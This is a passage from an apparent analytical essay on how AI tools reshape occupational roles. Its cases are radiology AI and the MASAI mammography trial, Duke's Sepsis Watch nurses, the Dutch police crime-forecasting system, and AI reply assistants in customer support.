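Black and colleagues estimated that Urban's radiologists started out knowing half of the procedures and its technologists a tenth, so R, the ratio of the two, is 5. The formula then gives the radiologists 69 percent of the new procedures. With the 45 percent of all procedures that only they know, they make about 76 percent of decisions. At Suburban, where the technologists started out knowing 30 percent, the same formula gives the radiologists about 49 percent of decisions.

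In the model, people learn by making decisions, and they learn faster when they make many more decisions than their current knowledge covers. A group that starts ahead therefore gets more practice and pulls further ahead. Over 260 simulated days, Suburban's technologists came to run most scans, while Urban's learned very little.

The model also covers knowledge of disease. If technologists know things about diagnosis that radiologists do not, radiologists stay away to avoid embarrassment. They then do not learn about CT, so the embarrassment remains likely. This reproduces what happened at Suburban after day 21. Black and colleagues conclude that hospitals gain most quickly from a new technology when the two occupations start with balanced expertise in operating it. This is useful advice for staffing a new unit, but the model cannot confirm it because they based the model on the same two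 hospitals it explains.

### Three departments and their AI tools

CT scanners gave radiologists more to interpret. AI tools produce interpretations, and radiologists have to decide what to do when these differ from their own. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied this in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer, and estimate bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured.

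In every department, the tools' results often contradicted a radiologist's first judgment without explanation, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer consistently used the results in their final judgments. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the AI's finding to their own knowledge. For example, a radiologist might return to a spot the tool has marked, ask what could have triggered the mark, then decide whether the first reading missed something. The breast cancer and bone age radiologists did not do this, and they did not use the AI results in their final decisions.

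Interrogating a result is integration work. The radiologists had to do it themselves, whereas hospital sepsis alarms led to new go-between jobs. Interrogation takes time, so departments under more pressure may skip it. The study tests the choice claim less well than Barley's because the departments had different tools and made different kinds of judgment. Small growths in the lung are easy to overlook in a large set of CT images, so a second look may simply have been more useful for lung scans. A stronger test would give several lung departments the same tool and teach only some of them to interrogate its results.

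### Showing radiologists a prediction

The most common way to divide the work is to show radiologists the AI's prediction and let them decide. *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) tested this in an experiment where professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI predictions did not. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, also recounts this result.

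Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. One is automation neglect, or giving the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then flags pneumonia, and given everything the radiologist already knows, this flag is six times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient doesn't. The odds should rise to 6 to 4, a 60 percent chance. A radiologist who gives the flag half its proper weight multiplies the odds by the square root of six, about 2.4, and arrives at only 38 percent.

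The other mistake is treating the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen, when both assessments come partly from the same X-ray. If the AI flagged the same faint shadow that worried the radiologist, the flag adds little. Once the shadow is taken into account, the flag might be only twice as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. The correct odds of pneumonia are then 2 to 4, or 33 percent. Counting the flag at full strength gives 60 percent again, because it counts the shadow twice. Automation neglect makes radiologists move too little towards the AI, while double counting can make them move too far. Accurate predictions can therefore help with some patients and hurt with others, leaving average performance unchanged.

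For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues favor giving each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who has the AI's prediction, unless someone finds a way to correct the mistakes. If a radiologist with AI is no more accurate than the better of the two alone, a hospital should use whichever suits the case and save the extra effort. But it is hard to know in advance which one suits a given case. Radiologists also have information that the AI lacks, such as the patient's history, which proved useful in the experiment.

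Rajpurkar later made a similar argument to hospitals. In July 2025, he and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology describes their three options. In the first, AI would prepare the patient's background before a radiologist interprets the images. In the second, a radiologist would interpret the images first and AI would draft the report. In the third, AI would handle some routine cases alone and radiologists would take the ambiguous or critical ones. Rajpurkar, whose company makes a system that looks for many conditions at once, told Radiology Today that the evidence on human bias comes from relatively narrow tools and that broader ones might work differently with people.

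Radiologists also change how they use AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted almost all of them.

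More agreement could mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had stopped checking. Deaths did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is a blunt measure of whether a radiologist read one scan correctly. The scan volumes are more relevant to a theory about roles. Scans increased by 16 percent, while the number per radiologist each month nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same scans, about 40 percent fewer radiologists were reading them each month. The hospital system may have concentrated the work among fewer people, which would be a considerable change in task allocation even though every scan still went to a radiologist.

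### Letting a score decide how many people read

Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The AI group had 53,043 women and the standard double-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

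*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening in the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 percent, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

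The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval, an 18 percent increase, was just within the trial's limit of 20 percent. Because the interval includes both increases and decreases, the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

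Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening catches, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. The AI figure is roughly the 6.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening divided by the sum of those and the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have been about 78 percent, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 with AI, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening, appeared after it was due, or never caused any trouble. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of them were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should make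 this clearer, since cancers caught early in the AI group should be missing from its later totals.

A small example shows how much radiologist time each way of allocating tasks takes. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, a reading takes 72 seconds, and looking at the AI's output adds 9 seconds. Suppose also that the triage rule sends 12 percent of mammograms to two readers, which matches the 44 percent fall in readings.

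| | Readings | Reader hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, no AI | 20,000 | 400 |
| Two readers, both shown the AI's prediction | 20,000 | 450 |
| AI score decides between one reader and two, who see its marks | 11,200 | 252 |

Showing the prediction to everyone adds 50 hours here. To match the 252 hours that reading takes under triage, it would have to speed radiologists up to about 45 seconds per reading, including the time spent on the AI's output. Triage's actual savings depend on which mammograms take longest to read. If the 1,200 high-scoring ones took twice as long as the rest, and looking at the AI's output took no extra time, triage would save 39 percent instead of 44.

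MASAI both triaged mammograms and showed radiologists the AI's predictions, so its result cannot be credited to triage alone. Removing a second reader cannot in itself find more cancers. The increase must have come from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at mammograms they knew had high scores. AI advice therefore apparently helped in Sweden, although it had not helped with the chest X-rays. The images, software and setting all differed, and any of these could be the reason. To separate the effects of triage and advice, a trial would need another group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks. MASAI had no such group, so although the new tool and the new division of work succeeded together, the trial does not establish whether they had to be designed together.

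The triage rule also changes what a radiologist is responsible for, because most mammograms no longer get a second reader who may catch what the first misses. The software's score determines which mammograms these are, so an update can change people's work without anyone revising the rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the software version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, so more than half of these cancers, which radiologists had missed, would still have gone to a single reader.

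### Radiologists' jobs a decade after the forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. According to Knowable Magazine, he was right about the technology, which now equals or exceeds radiologists' performance, but wrong about the jobs. The magazine cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by 26 percent or more over three decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was still growing fast. In November 2026, O'Donnell and Jones reported in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. This shortage shows that software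 for reading images has not removed the work of producing them, but it is not evidence about radiologists.

Hinton treated one task, reading images, as if it were the radiologist's whole role. It is a large part of the role, but someone also has to choose the right scan, discuss the result with other doctors and answer for the diagnosis. Cheaper reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. High pay and unfilled posts show that demand has exceeded supply so far, but not what demand would have been without AI, and a projection over three decades depends heavily on assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Sweden is short of breast radiologists, so a 44 percent cut in readings eases the shortage there. In a country with enough radiologists, the same cut could lead to some of them losing their jobs.

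Training has to change sooner than employment. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, accepts that AI should take over repetitive tasks it performs reliably, but warns that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice errors. Black and colleagues' model for CT suggests why that understanding may be hard to gain. If radiologists learn by making decisions, trainees who see the AI's answer first will make fewer decisions of their own and learn more slowly. A hospital could test this by having some trainees record their own reading before seeing the AI's, then comparing how many AI errors each group catches a year later.

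## New go-between jobs around a sepsis alarm and police crime forecasts

Some organizations put a person between an algorithm and the people who act on its output, whereas radiologists who use AI see its results themselves and decide what to do with them. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses passed on the results of a sepsis alarm to physicians, and in the Dutch police, intelligence officers passed on crime forecasts to police managers. Both groups ranked below the people they advised and could not explain how the algorithm reached its results. Duke's nurses remained advisers whom physicians could overrule, but the Dutch intelligence officers came to replace the forecasts with their own recommendations, and police managers followed these without noticing the change.

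### One alert at Duke

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection that is treatable but often hard to diagnose early. US hospitals report how often they complete a recommended bundle of tests and treatments within three and six hours. Before Duke introduced the new alarm, its emergency department gave antibiotics, took blood cultures and measured lactate within three hours for only 51 percent of its sepsis patients (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). Duke's earlier automatic alerts wore out the staff who received them and did not improve patients' outcomes.

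The developers of the new system, Sepsis Watch, therefore sent its alerts to rapid response nurses instead. These nurses have intensive-care experience and go to any patient in the hospital whose condition is getting worse. From November 2018, one of them on each 12-hour shift also monitored the emergency department on a tablet.

Every five minutes, Sepsis Watch pulled new data from the hospital's records and checked whether any emergency patient already met a fixed set of criteria for sepsis. Every hour, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of developing it soon. The tablet showed patients who met the criteria as black cards and those at high risk as red cards. The nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. The patient went on a treatment list only if the physician agreed that sepsis was probable. According to Duke Health, this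 decision started the three-hour and six-hour timers. The nurse then watched for missing items and phoned again if necessary.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and 7 were at high risk. If reading a chart and making the call took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the work would take more than five hours a day, or about 1,900 hours a year. Sendak and colleagues estimate that getting Sepsis Watch into use took about 8,000 hours of staff time. On these assumptions, the nurses would spend more time than that on charts and calls in a little over four years.

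Duke planned much of this role. Nurses and physicians helped design the software and the workflow together before anyone wrote code. The two groups had rarely dealt with each other, so in the four weeks before launch the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between them. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) had already described the tool as a socio-technical system, not just a model. Few AI projects come this close to what the Tavistock researchers meant by joint design.

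### What the nurses had to work out for themselves

The plan specified who should phone whom, but not how a nurse who had never seen the patient should raise the subject of sepsis with a busy physician. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Nurses grouped several patients into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. One always mentioned a detail from the chart, to show that this was "not like, a cold call".

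This diplomacy was integration work. It was necessary partly because nurses, who normally carry out physicians' instructions, were calling physicians to prompt them to consider a treatment. Some physicians worried that they might be sued for malpractice if they decided against treating a patient who later developed sepsis. Others asked why the system considered a patient high-risk, and the nurses couldn't say. Duke's clinical leaders had accepted a model that was harder to interpret in return for better performance, reasoning that treatment is largely the same whatever the cause of the sepsis. That was sensible for treating patients, but it left the nurses to defend scores they couldn't explain. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press article from the time, says the nurses had become "AI diplomats".

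The physicians also had a good reason to be irritated. The model's inputs included clinicians' own actions, such as ordering tests, because these made its predictions more accurate. One physician complained that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The physician already suspected infection, and the alert was based partly on the order that this suspicion had prompted. An input that improves a model's accuracy can therefore make its alerts less useful to the person who receives them. In Trist's terms, the calls were "made work" for the physicians. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to phone about patients whom a physician had already started to treat or had clearly judged not to have sepsis.

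The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the same nurses. *Repairing Innovation*, Data & Society's summary of their 2020 report, calls the nurses' efforts "repair work". Introducing an AI system breaks existing social arrangements, and somebody has to mend them before the technology can work as intended. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk based on the report, describes these breakages as being in norms and expectations. Elish and Watkins argue that repair work is often hidden and undervalued because people give credit for building AI and not for making it usable.

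In interviews, the nurses expressed pride in being the "Sepsis Watch nurse". One called it a totally new job title, and another preferred it to the physical work of the ward. Three of the eight had helped develop the program, which may have made them more positive. Dina Sarro, who worked on Sepsis Watch as a nurse, and Elish are both co-authors of the 2020 implementation paper. Duke gave the nurses a title, training and some public credit, but their tact on the phone is harder to recognize because a call that goes well leaves nothing to record. Duke's weekly reports counted patients and completed treatments, but not the calls or the effort that went into them.

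The idea of repair has since spread, and it has the same weakness as the general claim that both sides change. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, call constant breakdown and repair an inherent feature of the digital environment. If every digital system needs repair, we should expect to find some at Duke. It is more useful to ask how much repair a system needs and who does it. Nurses' leaders are still raising these questions. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviewed the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise about sepsis alerts and the work a new tool can add to a nurse's shift.

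### Whether patients benefited

Sendak and colleagues did not report outcomes. They registered a trial that would compare treatment before and after the launch. The main measure was completion of the bundle, and deaths were among the others. According to the trial registration on Veeva, the team also planned three rounds of interviews with clinicians, starting before the launch, so they expected that people's work might change and meant to check.

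The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says that the hospital's three-hour bundle compliance, as reported to the federal government, has doubled since the launch. This figure must use a different definition or group of patients from the implementation paper, because doubling that paper's 51 percent would give more than 100. *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a promotional case study, gives 73 percent compliance and a 31 percent fall in deaths from sepsis. It also credits Sepsis Watch with 62 percent fewer false alarms. HIMSS, a health technology association, restates this as 62 percent fewer false diagnoses, although a physician can dismiss a false alarm without making a false diagnosis. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025), a review, presents Duke's compliance figures from before the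 launch as evidence of improvement.

Even if compliance did rise substantially, which is plausible, the neural network may deserve little of the credit. Royer (2020), summarizing Elish and Watkins's report under the same title, notes that they asked whether the gains came from the nurses' reminder calls rather than the app's alerts. The question has some force because two-thirds of the patients flagged each day appeared because they met fixed criteria, which a simple program can check without machine learning. Duke had also found that patients often received some items of the bundle but missed the later ones, and a nurse with a list and a phone could fix that. To separate the effects, a hospital would need to have nurses phone about the black cards alone in some periods and about both colors in others.

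Duke kept using Sepsis Watch after the pilot and in June 2019 extended it to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™* page describes separate versions evolving at all three sites. Researchers have also tested the model on 205,005 patient visits at another health system, Summa Health. That test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but not whether anyone there will act on them.

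Other hospitals have done without this kind of go-between. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied two emergency departments in San Diego where nurses received the alert through the record system. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that automatically summoned the rapid response team when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. The team went out more often, and fewer patients died. This shows that a hospital can respond to an alert without a nurse first persuading a physician. However, the study found only an association with lower mortality, and the alarm covered more than sepsis, so it does not show that Duke's phone calls were unnecessary.

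### From messenger to adviser in the Dutch police

The Dutch police built a forecasting system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), to decide where to send patrols. Waardenburg's *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021) gives the full account of how one city's police used it, based on 31 months of fieldwork and 565 hours of observation. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva published a version as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022).

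CAS divided the country into small squares and estimated the chance of a burglary, car theft or similar crime in each. It used 28 variables about past crimes and 19 about the local population, such as average house prices. A map showed the riskiest squares in darker colors. Police managers did not want to deal with the map, so reading it became the job of intelligence officers. These were low-status back-office staff who had until then looked up records for police officers, work that required no knowledge of technology or policing.

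Nobody had planned the intelligence officers' role when the data scientists built CAS. Evaluators were surprised to notice it during a trial in five cities in 2015. They then wrote it into a formal procedure, under which the officers should update the forecasts with local news, add information, and explain why a crime was likely. The data scientists agreed with the procedure but assumed that the officers could follow it without understanding how CAS worked.

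Waardenburg distinguishes three stages in what followed:

| Stage | What managers received | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | A list of about 28 times and 56 places a week | CAS, copied out in full |
| Interpreter | Five times and two places, with notes | CAS, edited with police records |
| Curator | One slide with a short piece of advice | The officers' own analysis |

As messengers, the officers clicked through 168 combinations of time and crime type every week and typed the results into a document. They left nothing out because they didn't know what managers needed, and they assumed managers would understand what lay behind the forecasts. The managers found the list too long and ignored it.

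The officers then tried to learn about both sides. They showed police officers a forecast and asked what might explain it. They also learned that managers wanted very little text and, if possible, suspects. They began deleting forecasts that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in areas that had had none the week before, and adding notes about outdated locks or a nearby center for ex-convicts. Sometimes they added a suspect's name and photograph. This undid one of the safeguards in CAS, because the data scientists had left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

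The officers raised problems with CAS but could not persuade the data scientists. They found a likely reason in the police records for why CAS so often forecast burglaries in the morning. A victim who left home at 8:00 and returned at 18:00 reported the burglary as happening between those times, and CAS apparently counted it as 8:00. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer pointed out that CAS was forecasting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that it really was a parking area.

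Burglaries in the district fell by 47 percent in a year, the station won a national award, and managers gave CAS much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that burglars may have moved into cybercrime. Even if they had not, the figure would be poor evidence for CAS, because by then managers saw only the forecasts that the officers had kept. The drop still raised the officers' standing, and managers gave them about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings.

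Eventually the officers stopped relying on CAS. They had their local IT desk build a spreadsheet tool that sorted past crimes and averaged the periods in which they could have happened. The tool made no predictions, but the officers could see how it worked. They used CAS at most to confirm what they already thought, and their department head told them not to bother managers with how they reached their advice. The managers usually followed the advice, and one still praised CAS for giving direction to police work. One officer said the department now had "a seat at the table".

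So the officers were earning influence for themselves and praise for a system they had largely abandoned. Nobody compared their recommendations with the forecasts they had dropped, so it is unclear whether policing got better or worse. Their department head believed that human intelligence was by definition smarter than algorithms, but that claim needs evidence. The officers' method for timing burglaries looks better than the one they objected to, but an error in one part of CAS doesn't mean their judgment was better overall.

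### How much of the mystery was necessary

Waardenburg attributes the officers' final step to the opacity of machine learning, which kept them from accessing the reasoning behind a forecast. This explanation seems too strong for CAS, which used logistic regression, one of the easier methods to inspect. Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability. If recent burglaries add 1.5 to a square's score and house prices add 0.2, past crime matters much more than wealth in that forecast, and a program could print this beside the map.

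Such a list would have met much of the officers' need, although it would not reveal why burglars favor a street, and with 47 overlapping variables the contributions would need careful reading. One officer said that even the top three variables would help. Another wanted to know whether a forecast came from past crimes or from the makeup of the population, because the first called for patrols and the second for warning residents to improve their locks. The data scientists supplied a list of the variables but did not say which ones mattered in which places. They worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and thought the officers did not need technical details.

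The barrier was therefore at least partly organizational, which supports the choice claim. The same model could have come with reasons for its forecasts, and the officers might then have remained interpreters. At Duke, the nurses kept using a neural network that was hard to explain, so opacity alone does not determine whether a go-between abandons an algorithm.

### Who gains from standing in the middle

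Both cases fit the interdependence claim, but by itself that claim predicts only that some role will change, not which one or who will benefit. Herrmann's more specific prediction, that AI creates new sub-tasks for people, also fits both cases, but it doesn't predict who will gain from those sub-tasks.

Cherns's principle of correcting errors close to where they arise gives more guidance. Duke's staff could send comments from the tablet, and the project changed within months. At first, for instance, the rapid response nurse phoned the nurse in charge of intake, who was supposed to pass the message on. Duke later had the rapid response nurse call the patient's bedside nurse directly. The Dutch officers found errors and could not get anyone to correct them, so they built a substitute. This suggests that go-betweens who cannot get an algorithm's errors fixed will stop using it, and may not tell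 anyone. The prediction fits both cases, but it was drawn from them, so it needs testing elsewhere.

It does not explain why the officers gained so much more influence than the nurses. The difference is better explained by how easily the recipients could check what they heard than by how the roles were first designed. An emergency physician can examine the patient, knows a great deal about sepsis and will often find out within hours whether the nurse was right. One nurse would not argue with a physician, saying that the physician knew the patient while the nurse was only looking at a screen. Police managers had never studied the map and looked at their phones while the officers presented. If they sent a patrol and no burglary followed, the advice might have been wrong or the patrol might have scared the burglars away. Duke did limit the nurses' role from the start by requiring a physician's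 confirmation, but the Dutch police also had a formal procedure by the time the officers' influence grew, under which the officers were supposed to explain the forecasts, not replace them.

Black and colleagues' model of the CT units is consistent with this. In the model, the group that starts with more expertise extends its lead. The intelligence officers learned about policing, but the managers learned nothing about CAS. Duke's nurses gained experience with the app, but the physicians still knew more about the patients.

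If this is right, a go-between should gain the most influence where recipients know least and cannot easily check the advice. Duke's expansion could test this. The emergency physicians thought Sepsis Watch would be more useful to doctors in training and to community hospitals with fewer resources. When nurses phone these doctors, their suggestions should change treatment more often than with experienced physicians at the main hospital, even with the same model and the same rule that a physician must confirm. If the suggestions change treatment equally often in both groups, relative knowledge is not the explanation.

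## AI suggestions in customer support

An AI support assistant suggests replies directly to the worker who answers the customer, without a go-between like Duke's nurses or the Dutch intelligence officers. The worker has a few seconds to decide while the customer waits, and can ignore a suggestion without explaining why to anyone.

The assistant is a language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next word, and a developer has trained it further on a company's past customer conversations. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied one such assistant at a large American company that sells business software. Its developer started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and added conversations labeled with their results, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. The developer gave more weight to conversations by the company's best workers, then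 trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right technical document.

If a customer writes that they can't log in, the assistant might suggest a reassuring sentence and a question about the caps lock key. Only the worker sees these suggestions, and they can send them, edit them or write something else. The assistant suggests nothing on topics with too little training data.

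### A staggered rollout

Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom used the assistant during the study. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from American small businesses in chats that took about 40 minutes.

Most of the rollout took place in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. It was slow because workers first needed a three-hour training session and only two people could teach it. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that service would not suffer. On the average team, 5 percent of workers had the assistant in October 2020 and 70 percent had it by January. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each worker's results with the change among workers who did not yet have the assistant.

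| | Before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | up 0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | down 3.7 |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | up 0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | up 1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | no meaningful change |
| Chats in which the customer asks for a manager | about 6% | down by almost a quarter |
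| Departures among staff with under six months' service | 25% | down about 10 points |

Shorter chats alone would have let workers handle about 9 percent more chats per hour. The actual increase was about 15 percent, so workers must also have handled more chats at once.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have inflated the estimated gain in issues resolved per hour if they favored workers who were about to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by using the date when a worker's office or team first got access, which depends less on the individual, and the estimated gain became larger.

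The gains were largest for less skilled and less experienced workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small decline in both resolution rate and customer satisfaction. New workers, who started at about 1.8 issues per hour, reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant and in eight to ten months without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first draft, from 2023, reported slightly different gains of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices.

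Customers also treated the workers better, as measured by the tone of their messages, which improved by half a standard deviation. The workers' own tone was already very positive and hardly changed. Customers might have reacted worse if they had found the suggested replies insincere. The fall in departures is less certain than the other results, because the company may have given the assistant to workers who seemed likely to stay.

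### How the best workers' methods spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant passes on the best workers' methods to the others. These workers ask more questions before offering a solution, for instance, which saves time later. They may not be able to explain everything they do, but a model can learn patterns from their conversations. Before the assistant, workers learned from a weekly meeting with a manager, who had often read only a few of their chats and might only tell them to work faster.

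Several findings fit this explanation. After the rollout, less skilled workers changed their wording more than the best workers did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. During outages, workers who had used the assistant for several months finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that they had learned from it, although outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

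The AI assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, cutting chat time by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common ones. Workers already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets. They had less practice with unusual problems, but the chats of thousands of workers contained enough examples for the assistant to learn from.

Some of the gain may have come from the language model's general ability to write rather than from colleagues' methods. The assistant made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines. Telus, a Canadian telecom company, has gone further by building a tool that changes call center workers' accents as they speak. IESE Insight quotes Sampsa Samila, a professor at the IESE business school, asking what message this sends to workers "whose accents are treated as something to be corrected".

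An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a similar difference between weak and strong workers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These workers used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats.

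Access to the assistant raised average ratings slightly and shortened chats by 1 percent. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 percent of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that the company had not changed its rules on what workers could offer. The assistant could help a worker explain a refund rule more quickly, but it gave the worker no authority to make an exception. Sociotechnical theorists would suggest changing that authority along with the software, but the experiment did not test this.

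Ratings rose by 0.81 points out of five for the weakest fifth of workers and fell by 0.28 for the strongest fifth. Customers of the strongest fifth also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues think the assistant led these workers to switch between chats more, leaving customers waiting, but their evidence is only suggestive.

The gain for the weakest workers looks too large. Ni and colleagues ranked workers by their ratings over the previous four weeks, but customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, so some workers must have ranked low through bad luck and would have recovered anyway. Among the weakest fifth of workers with the assistant, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and this rise is almost exactly the size of the estimated effect. The estimate therefore implies that almost none of the rise was natural recovery, which would be surprising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues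 looked for the same problem in their data and found no strong sign of it.

### What the best workers get in return

The best workers gained the least from the assistant, although they supplied its most valuable training examples. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay. Workers earned these bonuses by meeting individual targets, such as chats per hour, and received none for methods that the assistant passed on to others.

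Experts could even lose money. Suppose the bonus requires 2.5 resolved issues per hour and an expert resolves 2.8. The assistant doesn't make the expert faster, but it lifts many novices above 2.5. The company then raises the target to 3, and the expert loses the bonus despite working as fast as before. These figures are invented, but managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that companies commonly raise targets when too many workers meet them.

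This breaks Cherns's principle of support congruence, because the company needs good examples from its experts but pays them only for speed and results. It may also make the assistant worse. The best workers increasingly followed its suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions will have fewer new solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline during their study and suggest paying people for contributing to the model's training. One manager told them that some contact centers already ask highly skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. That could become a recognized role, like the "Sepsis Watch nurse", if companies pay workers for it and set aside time for them to do it.

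### When a chatbot takes the easy queries

At Alibaba, customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a person only if it does not solve their problem, which changes the mix of work that support staff receive. Waardenburg (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, argues that research on AI that "enhances" work is too optimistic and should examine unintended effects on workers' safety. One possible effect is the loss of easy tasks that let workers rest. The psychotherapist Amy Morin told Fortune (2026) that people who do only demanding tasks tire much faster.

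As an example with invented figures, suppose a support center gets 1,000 calls a day. Half are easy and take 4 minutes each, and half are hard and take 12. Workers rate the strain of an easy call as 1 and of a hard call as 4. A chatbot then takes all the easy calls, and the company either keeps its 20 workers or cuts them to 15.

| | Before the chatbot | After, 20 workers | After, 15 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
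| Calls answered by people | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Total minutes | 8,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Average minutes per call | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Average strain per call | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes on calls per worker | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Hard calls per worker | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| Total strain per worker | 125 | 100 | 133 |

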